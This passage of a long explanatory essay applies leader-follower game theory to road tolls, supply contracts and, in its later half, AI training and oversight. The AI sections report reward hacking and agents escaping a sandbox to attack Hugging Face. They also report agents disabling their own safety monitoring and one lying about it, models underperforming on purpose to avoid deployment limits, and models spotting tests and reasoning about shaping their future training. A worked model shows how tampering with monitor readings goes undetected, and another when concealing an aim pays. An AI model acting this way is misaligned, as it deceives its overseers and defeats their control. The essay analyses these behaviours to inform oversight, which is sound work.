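In 1975, Singapore began charging cars S$3 a day to enter its centre during the morning peak. Traffic in the charged hours fell by more than 40%. Some drivers waited until the charge ended at 9:30, and within weeks the government had extended it to 10:15. Since 1998 Singapore has charged electronically, with different rates for different places and times. Its Land Transport Authority regularly compares traffic speeds with a target range and raises or lowers the rates accordingly, without needing to know any driver's cost function.

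Stockholm provides unusually clear evidence because it introduced a congestion charge, removed it and then brought it back. During a trial from January to July 2006, traffic across the boundary of the charged area fell by about a fifth. Most of that traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell again after the charge became permanent in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) found that the reduction had lasted. Most residents opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it in a referendum afterwards.

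In February 2003, London began charging drivers £5 a day to enter a central zone. In the first year, Transport for London reported 18% less traffic entering the zone and about 30% less delay. Within five years, delays had returned to roughly their level before the charge, although traffic entering the zone remained lower. Transport for London attributed this largely to roadworks and to road space reallocated to buses and pedestrians, which left less room for other traffic.

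New York's charge began on 5 January 2025. Most drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. The MTA, the public authority that runs the toll and much of the region's public transport, reports in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than expected, a fall of 11%. Morning rush-hour speeds at the crossings into and out of the zone rose by an average of 23%. Inside the zone, speeds rose by only 4% for weekday traffic and 2.3% for buses.

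The 11% figure depends on an estimate of how many vehicles would have come without the toll, so it has the same weakness as an electricity baseline, although drivers aren't paid for the difference. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) instead compares counts from the same cameras. It found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were a further 3.4% below the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while taxis and for-hire cars, which pay a smaller charge on each trip, rose by 2%.

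The toll's effect on congestion is less clear. SparkyData reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest on record, while a working paper based on Google Maps estimates that traffic in the zone moves about 11% faster than it would without the toll. Both can be true if other causes slowed traffic at the same time. Pigou's toll charges drivers for the delay they cause, but New York's cameras record only entries, so a car that has paid can drive around the zone all day at no further charge.

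New York's toll was meant to fund public transport as well as cut congestion. The Transportation Research Board (TRB) published a list of the programme's three goals in 2026, and the first is to support $15 billion of investment in public transport. The MTA's preliminary estimate is that the toll raised over $550 million after costs in its first year. *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* (6sqft, 2026) reports that the price follows a fixed schedule and will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Drivers can therefore plan for it, but unlike Singapore's rates, it will not change with traffic speed.

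The leader's commitment also faced political challenges. New York's governor paused the scheme in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start at $15, and revived it later that year at $9. The federal government then tried to revoke its approval. A federal judge ruled in spring 2026 that this was unlawful, and in November the same administration offered other cities $100 million in grants for purposes including similar charges, according to *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026).

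### Sharing revenue in a supply chain

A manufacturer that sells through a shop is a leader too. It announces a wholesale price, and the shop decides how many units to order. Suppose each unit costs 2 to make and the shop can sell $q$ units at a price of $14 - q$ each. A single firm that owned both businesses would sell 6 units at 8 each and make a profit of 36.

When the firms are separate, the shop orders $(14-w)/2$ units at a wholesale price of $w$. The manufacturer earns $(w-2)(14-w)/2$, which is highest at $w = 8$. The shop then orders only 3 units and sells them at 11. Each firm adds a margin without regard to the other's lost sales, so the price is higher than the one that would maximise their combined profit. Economists call this double marginalisation.

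Now suppose the manufacturer cuts the wholesale price to 2/3, well below its own cost, and takes two thirds of the shop's revenue. The shop's profit becomes

$$\tfrac13(14-q)q - \tfrac23 q = \tfrac13(12-q)q,$$

which is exactly a third of the profit of the whole chain. The shop does best by maximising the total, so it orders 6 units.

| Arrangement | Units | Shop price | Manufacturer's profit | Shop's profit | Total |
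|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 6 | 8 | | | 36 |
| Wholesale price of 8 | 3 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Wholesale price of 2/3 and shared revenue | 6 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Both firms and the customers gain, but the manufacturer must be able to see the shop's revenue. If the shop hid a quarter of its sales, its profit would rise to about 20 and the manufacturer's would fall to about 15.8, less than it earned under an ordinary wholesale price.

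Video rental shops widely adopted revenue-sharing contracts in 1998, after computers made it practical to track each rental. A tape of a new film had typically cost a shop about $65, so shops bought few copies and customers often found none left. Under revenue sharing, a shop paid perhaps $8 for the tape and gave the distributor part of each rental fee. In *Vertical Contracts in the Video Rental Industry*, Julie Holland Mortimer (2008) estimated that the change raised the profits of both distributors and shops by about 10% on popular titles and by more on less popular ones, and that customers also benefited substantially. These estimates come from a model fitted to shops' choices of contracts and stock, because the contracts were not assigned at random. Disney later sued the rental chain Blockbuster, alleging that it had underpaid under its revenue-sharing agreement.

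Katok and Wu (2009), in *Contracting in Supply Chains*, tested contracts in a laboratory where the shop had to order before it knew the demand. Each participant played the shop or the supplier against a computer, so nobody had to guess how another person would behave. In a buyback contract, the supplier refunds part of the price of unsold goods. Both buyback and revenue-sharing contracts increased the chain's total profit compared with a plain wholesale price, but by less than the theory predicts.

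The two contracts can give a shop the same payoffs. Suppose a product sells for 12. A shop that pays 1 per unit and keeps a third of its revenue makes 3 on each unit sold and loses 1 on each unit left over. A shop that pays 9 per unit and gets 8 back for each unsold one makes and loses the same amounts. Katok and Wu found that people still did not generally behave the same way under both contracts. A leader that relies on the follower's calculated best response would miss this difference, because the calculation includes only the final payoffs.

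### Solved models and posted prices

Very few of these leaders solved a Stackelberg game. The patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport came from one, but none of the electricity prices or city tolls described here was computed as the optimum of a leader-follower model. Planners in Stockholm and New York came closest, by simulating how drivers would respond to a few candidate charges. Revenue sharing matches a contract that theorists can derive, but distributors negotiated their terms without knowing each shop's demand curve.

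In 2012 Groot and colleagues wrote that applying ordinary and reverse Stackelberg games in real life "remains a challenge", and that researchers mostly used applications to illustrate the theory. They describe a calculation for three parallel highway links, one of them toll-free, in which a toll proportional to traffic flow served the road authority better than a constant toll or one that varied only with time. The model assumed that the authority had no uncertainty about its drivers. They also cite a 1982 model of electricity prices that adapt to demand, which was proved stable but not tested on customers.

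A leader that can adjust a simple price often doesn't need the full solution. On Pigou's two roads, the best split is half the drivers on each, and it depends only on the roads. The leader can therefore count cars, raising the toll while more than half the drivers use the short road and lowering it when fewer do. Like the adaptive charge on the factory's output, this reaches the optimum without an estimate of the follower's private costs, here $\beta$. Singapore's reviews work in much the same way but use traffic speed instead of a count of cars.

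The method suits tolls and household electricity prices because thousands of people face the same price, and each is too small to gain by misleading the leader. A camera or meter records the action that determines the bill, and the law requires people to pay. Video distributors dealt with some much larger followers, but they had computer records of each rental and could go to court over the accounts.

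Demand response also had meters and legal enforcement, but it paid for the difference between metered electricity use and a baseline, an estimate of what use would otherwise have been. Each paper mill's baseline was calculated from its own use, so the mill could move it by 3 megawatts or more in a week. An operator can reduce this influence by calculating the baseline from similar customers, as the British researchers did when they measured savings against a control group. This is easy with millions of households but much harder with a paper mill, because few other customers resemble it.

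## What has the leader-follower model contributed to AI training and oversight?

AI systems can exploit their developers' rewards much as the Maine paper mills exploited the grid operator's baseline. Developers call this reward hacking. A developer wants good behaviour but has to commit to a reward that a computer can calculate, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns that reward. In the leader-follower model, the developer is the leader, the reward is the leader's announced policy, and the system in training is the follower.

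Researchers have also used the model to decide what to audit and to set terms for AI agents at work. The vocabulary fits all of these uses, but the theorems may not apply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates links between game theory and machine learning that a theorem supports from mere resemblances. When a theorem supports the link, the solution of one problem carries over to the other, while a resemblance can fail without warning. For example, a program learning among others faces an ordinary single-player problem if the others stay fixed, but not if they are learning too.

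### The best reward to train on

Reward hacking resembles the earlier example in which the leader saw only total effort and the follower favoured the easy task, but the results can be much worse. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, describe an incident in July 2026 when OpenAI was testing agents in environments that should have been isolated. To get a higher test score, the agents got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compromising parts of its production systems.

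Developers often train a language model by first asking people to compare pairs of answers. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat this last step as the follower's problem. For a given prompt, the follower chooses the probabilities $\rho$ of its answers $y$ to solve

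$$\max_{\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\,[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\rho_0$ the original probabilities, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, and $\beta$ the weight on staying close. The best response has an exact formula:

$$\rho(y) \propto \rho_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In the paper's example, a model asked about politics gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $\beta = 1$.

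| Reward for left-leaning answer | Reward for neutral answer | Chance of neutral answer | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

Training on the user's true values has little effect because the follower must also stay close to its previous behavior. The leader gets better results by exaggerating how much the user's values differ from that behavior.

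The exaggeration must be limited because reward models make mistakes. Suppose the original model gives a garbled answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer at 12. If the rewards for all other answers match the user's true values, the trained model would give the garbled answer 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore keep every reward between 0 and a bound $B$, so training can make an answer at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was, which is about 20 times for $B = 3$. The garbled answer would then appear less than 1% of the time.

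The best rewards within the bound follow from a short calculation. Raising the reward for an answer makes it more common at the expense of all the others. If $v(y)$ is the answer's value to the user, the effect on the user's expected value is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[v]}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{\rho(y)}{\beta}\,\big(v(y) - \mathbb{E}[v]\big).$$

This is positive for answers better than the current average and negative for worse ones. The leader should therefore give the full reward $B$ to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold must equal the average value that these rewards produce. Wang and colleagues prove that exactly one such threshold exists, and they estimate it from a sample of the original model's answers.

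Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, the original model gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and $B = 3$. Rewarding only the best answer produces an average value of 1.48. The middle answer is worth less than that, so it should get no reward, even though the user prefers it to the worst one. Rewarding both the middle and best answers would lower the average to 1.16. But if the original model gave the best answer only 1% of the time and the middle one 39%, rewarding only the best would produce an average of 0.66, and rewarding both would produce 0.95. The leader therefore needs to set the threshold for rewarding an answer separately for each prompt.

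A sharp threshold treats two nearly equal answers very differently, so in practice Wang and colleagues use a smooth curve around the threshold. They tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models, steering each model as it generated text instead of retraining it. The table gives the average reward for one of their two steering methods on questions from two public datasets.

| Model and dataset | No steering | Original reward | Reward rescaled to a fixed range | Stackelberg shaping |
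|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

Shaping helped every time, but most of the improvement came from steering itself, with or without shaping. GPT-4, as judge, rated the shaped answers better than or equal to the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 60% on this measure, so the advantage is modest.

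The Stackelberg analysis is useful here because it derives the threshold directly from the follower's best response. This is possible because the designer wrote the follower's objective, including the penalty for straying. The leader still has to estimate what the user wants, and a mistake in that estimate matters more after shaping, because a bad answer that scores above the threshold gets the full reward.

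### Preferences that form a circle

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while 35% prefer the order B, C, A and 25% the order C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

For such cases, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a leader that writes an answer and a follower that reads it and tries to write one people would prefer. In the example, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader wins 40% of comparisons with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it chooses A. If the two wrote at the same time, the leader could win half by choosing A, B and C at random with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Moving first therefore hurts the leader, as in rock-paper-scissors.

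The benefits are a leader that answers consistently and a follower that can improve on the answer. A user who dislikes A can ask the follower for another answer and get C, then B. Pásztor and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The followers outperformed models trained by standard methods and improved answers from other models without further training. The leaders did about as well as models trained for simultaneous play.

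In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues used the same order of moves to find mistakes in preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. They trained five of these models on different data. The leader tries to write an answer that will make the five models agree whatever the alternative, and the follower writes an alternative that makes them disagree as much as possible. Disagreement was a useful sign of likely error, since the models' average verdict was right 92% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement but only 59% of the time in the tenth with the most. All the trained models had 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model replaced human judges.

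| Share of all comparisons generated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and a confirmed mistake | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Any mistake | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training the pair doubled the number of flagged mistakes per comparison generated. But human judgments usually cost far more than generated text, and about 44% of the untrained pair's high-disagreement comparisons were mistakes, compared with 30% for the trained pair. A developer could therefore generate more text with the untrained pair and send the flagged comparisons to people. Training would still be worthwhile if it exposed mistakes that the untrained pair rarely produces. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the mistakes makes a preference model harder to exploit.

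They proved that their game has a single equilibrium, and that their algorithm converges to it if the follower learns faster than the leader. The convergence proof covers players that store a separate probability for every possible answer, which no language model does. The theorem therefore guided the design of the algorithm for language models but does not guarantee that this version reaches the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that Stackelberg methods for alignment make a related assumption, that the follower actually plays a best response.

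### Where to send the auditors

In February 2026, Kim, Choo and colleagues proposed using security games to allocate checks on AI in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. A developer, like the airport police, has too few inspectors to check everything. It could use a security game to decide which human feedback to recheck for sabotage, which fields of use to test before release, and which models to trust with which tasks. Sabotage that alters only 1–5% of the preference data can noticeably change a model's answers. When assigning reviewers, the developer has to weigh coding mistakes, which may be frequent but minor, against medical mistakes, which may be rarer but more harmful.

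Kim and colleagues report no experiment, so this is only an argument so far. The theorems about security games would apply if the developer knew how much each failure would harm it and what an attacker would gain, but Kim and colleagues list estimating these payoffs as an unsolved problem. They treat attackers as people, such as annotators who submit false feedback, or simply as the worst case, and deliberately avoid treating the AI model itself as a player.

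The theory does explain why an auditor should commit. *Audit Games*, which introduced the model in 2013, considers a hospital that checks whether employees misuse patient records, and finds that commitment serves the hospital better than any Nash equilibrium. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game that shows the reason. A solver gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving and loses $L$ if an auditor catches it. The auditor earns $c$ for a catch and pays $a$ for each audit, plus $f$ for a false alarm. If neither can commit, the equilibrium is

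$$P(\text{solver behaves}) = \frac{c-a}{c+f}, \qquad P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{L}.$$

With $c = 4$, $a = f = 1$, $\Omega = 1$ and $L = 2$, the solver behaves 60% of the time and the auditor checks 50% of the time. Doubling the penalty $L$ halves the checks to 25%, but the solver still behaves 60% of the time. If the auditor could commit to checking slightly more than half the time, the solver would always behave at the original penalty.

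The solver must also know about the commitment. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives the same threshold for a committed and visible audit: the chance of an audit times the penalty must at least equal the gain from cheating. If the audit is hidden, people respond to their own estimate of that chance, which may be lower than the actual chance.

Agarwal and colleagues trained both players instead of committing the auditor to a strategy in advance. Their solver was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that could write a program or decline, and their auditor wrote tests to expose bugs. A controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked best. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On 400 new problems, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a simple fixed reward,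 but the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The equilibrium analysis explains why fixed rewards may fail, but the controller found its rewards by trial and error.

### Contracts for AI agents

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a client who delegates work to someone using language models. The client can't see which model the contractor chooses or how much computing it buys, so it pays a share of the value of the result. Suppose a cheap model produces work worth 6 at a cost of 1, and a better one produces work worth 12 at a cost of 3. A contractor that receives a share $s$ prefers the better model if

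$$12s - 3 \ge 6s - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \tfrac13.$$

The client keeps 8 if it pays a third, but only 5 if it pays a sixth, which just covers the cheap model's cost. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to the results of real language models on two question sets, then let simple learning algorithms play both roles. The algorithms settled close to the predicted contract. The theorem applies as usual here because the follower is whoever pays for the computing, and its costs are real.

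It is less clear how contracts affect language models' behavior. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues had some models offer contracts and others choose how much costly effort to exert. The models favored enforceable incentives over trust, and more deliberation brought them closer to the theoretical equilibrium. But a model may play such a game well because its training data included a lot of economics, even if payment would not change how it behaves in other tasks. Phelps and Ranson found that in a shopping task, a model's earlier training could outweigh its user's wishes.

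In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested how incentive wording affected a model's performance on 60 practical tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. A program checked the results. With a neutral prompt, the model solved 54 tasks. When told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, it solved 52, a difference that could easily be chance. Su also tried sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more time to think, and allowing a second attempt at any task. Together, these changes solved all 60, at almost five times the cost.

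Su concludes that allocating resources works when changing the wording doesn't. But the second change mostly replaced the agent with a better one, so it isn't evidence that any agent responded to an incentive. The result on wording is also limited, because the bonus was fictitious and the model could have gained only six more tasks. The method of Wei and colleagues requires each follower's reward function, which nobody has for a language model in use, so the theorems can't be applied to one.

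### Offers to an AI system

A developer could also bargain with the AI system itself, offering it something it values in return for cooperating or revealing a flaw it has been hiding. If the system weighs such offers, the earlier results on promises and private information apply, and they suggest several objections to such bargaining.

The system may doubt that the developer will pay after learning of the flaw, or suspect that the offer is only a test. The developer could respond by depositing the payment with an independent party in advance and by building a public record of keeping smaller promises.

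Offers of payment may also attract false confessions. Suppose one system in ten is hiding a flaw and the developer pays 5 for any confession. All ten have a reason to confess, so the developer pays 50 and has nine imaginary flaws to investigate. If it pays only after engineers reproduce the flaw, it pays 5. This condition works for a concealed bug but not for a hidden aim, which engineers may have no way to confirm.

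The choice of reward matters too. Su warns that an agent that benefits from continuing to operate has something to lose from being shut down, and that a capable one could learn to protect itself. Su's scheme therefore makes resets easy, starts agents with few permissions and rewards only verified results. A developer could instead promise something that doesn't depend on the system's survival, such as a donation to a cause. But the developer would first have to find out whether the system cares about any cause, and the system's answers may only reflect what it has learned to say.

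### Limits instead of incentives

A developer can avoid many of these questions by controlling what a system is able to do. Suppose the leader in the worked example could restrict the follower to actions between 4.5 and 5.5 while keeping its own action at 0. The follower would choose 4.5, and the leader's cost would be 0.25 for any value of $t$. The affine rule, by contrast, could fail if the leader misjudged $t$.

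Su proposes five levels of permission for AI agents. At the lowest level, an agent can only read files and messages. The next three levels let it write drafts, send messages, and run code, in that order. At the top level, it can spend money or sign documents, but a person has to approve each action. An agent moves up after a record of verified work and down after an incident. The software that connects the agent to its tools has to enforce the level, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

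In Su's simulation, replacing this system with a fixed middle level nearly halved the value produced per unit of cost, while raising the bonus by 50% had no detectable effect. The simulated agent follows Su's formulas, so these results illustrate the argument but don't show how a real agent would respond.

Limits can't completely replace incentives. Permission to send messages doesn't make the messages good, and a limit strict enough to prevent every harmful action would block many useful ones. Developers therefore still need rewards in training to improve what the system does within its limits. Agarwal and colleagues present their reward scheme as an addition to containment and permissions.

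Limits also depend on the developer knowing what the system can do. To isolate its agents, OpenAI needed to know whether they could escape, even though it didn't need to know their objectives.

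## Which assumptions would a capable AI follower break?

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold for a follower that has one fixed cost function, cares about something the leader controls, does not tamper with the leader's instruments and does not try to influence the leader's later rules. The leader must also be able to predict the follower's response, and separate followers must not act as a single player. A household on an electricity tariff meets these conditions closely enough. In 2026 researchers began to find out how closely language models meet them.

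### An objective that training changes

The affine rule takes its slope from the follower's cost function, so that function must exist before the leader designs the rule and stay the same afterwards. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a system more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, so the rewards help form the objective they are supposed to steer.

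Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model saved during an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two versions of each checkpoint by training it further on thousands of invented documents. In one version's documents, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other version's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Both versions then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

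A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behavior had come to depend more on what it had learned about the grader's rewards, even against its developers' wishes. On 14 coding evaluations, it also became more likely to side with the grader during the run, while its choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

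Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The variety of the training may explain the difference. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks are diverse enough. Developers might be able to test such explanations with the method in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

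Training can even strengthen tendencies that have no effect on the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes each training step with a law that also governs natural selection:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, z).$$

Here $z$ is the strength of a trait in an output, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones flatter the user. A step that raises the share of correct answers from a half to two thirds also raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 53%. If nothing else changes, that share will reach 60% when every answer is correct, even though no grader rewarded flattery.

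The leader in the worked example now needs a rule that suits the follower produced by training on that rule. Suppose the follower starts with $t = 1$, and training it on a slope of $B$ changes this to $t = 1 + 0.2B$. The leader measures $t = 1$ and trains the follower on a slope of 2. This raises $t$ to 1.4, so the follower plays 5.9 and the leader's cost is 4.1 instead of zero. The leader can measure $t$ again, train a fresh copy of the original follower on the slope that would suit the new value, and repeat. The slope settles at about 1.53, which is the right slope for the follower it produces, with $t = 1.31$. This repair works only if the follower doesn't disguise its objective, because the leader needs a reliable measurement of $t$ in every round.

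### One cost function or several

A follower that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no cost function, and its best response is undefined. The most direct test would be to offer a model the same options in many combinations and look for such cycles. The 2026 experiments provide less direct evidence because they check whether a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another.

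Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader influenced three unrelated choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and found that the three results were highly correlated. This looks more like one disposition than three separate habits. But the growth of reward-seeking over the o3 run varied between evaluations, and they define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might try to please users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders when it writes code.

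*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the scores it gave its own answers. The 60 runs produced 60 somewhat different characters, including one that professed love for the universe and another that was loyal to the Party. Each trained model was still largely consistent across questions. A leader that finds its follower consistent may therefore still not know the follower's objective, because two runs on the same prompts in the same order can end with different objectives.

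Some researchers would drop the assumption that a model has a single objective. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing a model as a collection of computations, each activated by certain contexts and made more or less influential by training. On this view, a cost function at best summarizes how the model behaves in one kind of situation.

A leader can handle a follower whose $t$ varies by situation if it can tell the situations apart. Suppose the follower acts as if $t = 1$ in conversation and $t = 1.5$ when coding. A single rule based on the average $t$, with slope 1.6, gives the leader a cost of 0.9 in conversation and 2.6 in coding. If the leader in effect treats the model as two followers, using slope 2 for conversation and slope 4/3 for coding, both costs fall to zero. It still can't tell which slope to use in a new situation, because it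 has no estimate of $t$ there.

### What does the leader control that the follower wants?

A threat works only if carrying it out would make the follower worse off. Training does not depend on this condition, because a training update changes the probabilities of an AI system's outputs whether or not the system cares about reward. But the updates usually stop once the system is deployed, and an incentive then has to affect something the system already pursues.

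A system that pursues the grader's approval is easy to steer while a grader is watching, but Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing fixes how it will behave when no grader is present. Some systems may seek approval only as a means to another end, such as avoiding modification. The training reward would work as intended on these systems until graders could no longer affect that end, and then the systems would have no reason to keep pleasing them.

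One consequence a developer does control is whether it deploys a model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. The finished version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capabilities training. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment or for the model's capabilities were at least part of the motive. So the model did respond to a consequence its developer controls, but announcing that consequence gave it a reason to hide what it could do, which made the test less informative.

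A developer could look for rewards that a system does value, but would then face the problems with promises and false confessions described in the previous section. Otherwise, the developer has to shape the system's dispositions before deployment and limit its actions afterwards.

### Readings that the follower can change

A leader that punishes deviations has to detect them. The earlier sections allowed for noise, missing data and dishonest reports, but they assumed that the follower could not interfere with the leader's own instruments.

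Suppose the leader in the worked example applies $u_L = 2y - 10$ to a reading $y$ of the follower's action, and the follower can add $m$ to the reading at a cost of $km^2$. The follower minimises

$$u_L^2 + u_F^2 - u_L u_F + km^2, \qquad \text{with } u_L = 2(u_F + m) - 10,$$

and the solution is

$$u_F = \frac{5k}{1+k}, \qquad m = \frac{5}{1+k}.$$

| Cost of tampering, $k$ | Follower plays | Reading | Leader's cost |
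|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering possible | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The reading is exactly 5 however easy the tampering is, so the leader never punishes anyone and its records look the same as they would under perfect compliance. A heavier penalty for low readings does not help, because there are no low readings. The leader needs a second instrument that the follower cannot reach, or a design that makes the first one harder to alter.

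*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026). A clear instruction to leave monitoring alone might fix excess zeal, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring would look for another way. In both cases the leader loses reliable information about the agent, so it should put the monitor beyond the agent's permissions without waiting to learn the cause.

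A follower can also make measurements of its behaviour unreliable by acting differently when it recognises a test. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests. OpenAI also found that a broader habit, which it calls metagaming, became more common in both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about how an environment scores or oversees the model, beyond anything in the task as described.

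A model can game even a test for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues show a model deciding to follow users' preferences because it expects graders to reward that choice. They therefore taught their models about the grader through further training, since a capable model might suspect a trap if the prompt stated the grader's preferences.

### Acting to shape the next version

In adaptive incentive design, a follower that looks ahead can mislead the leader about its objective. In training, the follower's response can change the follower itself as well as the leader's rule.

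In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that Z.ai's language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. This happened in environments that mentioned neither training nor future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during RL.

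In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. Such a follower could even help a developer whose reward contained a mistake. But it could use the same reasoning to protect a bad goal, and its good behaviour during training would look the same in both cases.

Suppose a model has an aim of its own that is worth 1 to it in each task where it acts on it. The developer watches 1,000 training tasks and then removes any aim it has seen. A model that acts on the aim gets its benefit for those 1,000 tasks and never again. A model that hides the aim gets nothing at first and the benefit in every later task. If it discounts each task by a factor $\delta$ relative to the one before, hiding pays when

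$$\delta^{1000} > \tfrac12,$$

which means a discount of less than about 0.07% per task. Watching 10,000 tasks would lower this to 0.007%, but no finite period deters a follower that does not discount and expects to work for longer than it was watched.

A leader facing a patient follower can sometimes commit to ignoring the follower's earlier choices. A developer cannot do this when training an AI system, because training changes the system in response to its choices. The developer can still read what the system writes while working and look for reasoning about training updates. Højmark and Newman recommend doing this throughout the training run, not only on the finished model, because such reasoning is most worrying during training.

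### When the follower is the better planner

Every Stackelberg solution requires the leader to predict the follower's response. A developer can sample an AI system's responses to a few policies, but sampling is a different problem from computing an optimum. Garrido-Merchán warns that a method valid for planning with a known model may be unusable for learning from samples.

The developer may not know which actions the follower can take. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

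An action the leader doesn't know about can do more harm to a leader that demands a lot of the follower than to one that demands little. Suppose the follower in the worked example discovers a way to make itself immune to the leader's action at a cost of 10. Complying with the affine rule would cost it 25, so it chooses immunity and plays 0. The rule then commits the leader to playing −10, which costs the leader 125 and has no effect on the follower. If the leader had known about the loophole, it could have aimed for an outcome that costs the follower just under 10, at a cost to itself of about 2.9. If it had instead announced a fixed action of 2, the follower's cost would have been only 3, so the follower would have had no reason to use the loophole and the leader's cost would have stayed at 20.

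A leader that suspects its follower plans better than it does should therefore ask for less than it calculates it could enforce, since a heavier burden makes more loopholes worth finding. A robust contract can also help, such as the fixed share of output described in the section on private objectives, which guarantees the leader some payoff once it knows one action the follower could take. The guarantee holds only if the leader can measure the true output. A capable follower might find a way to inflate the measurement, and the contract would then reward it for doing so.

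### Copies that choose alike

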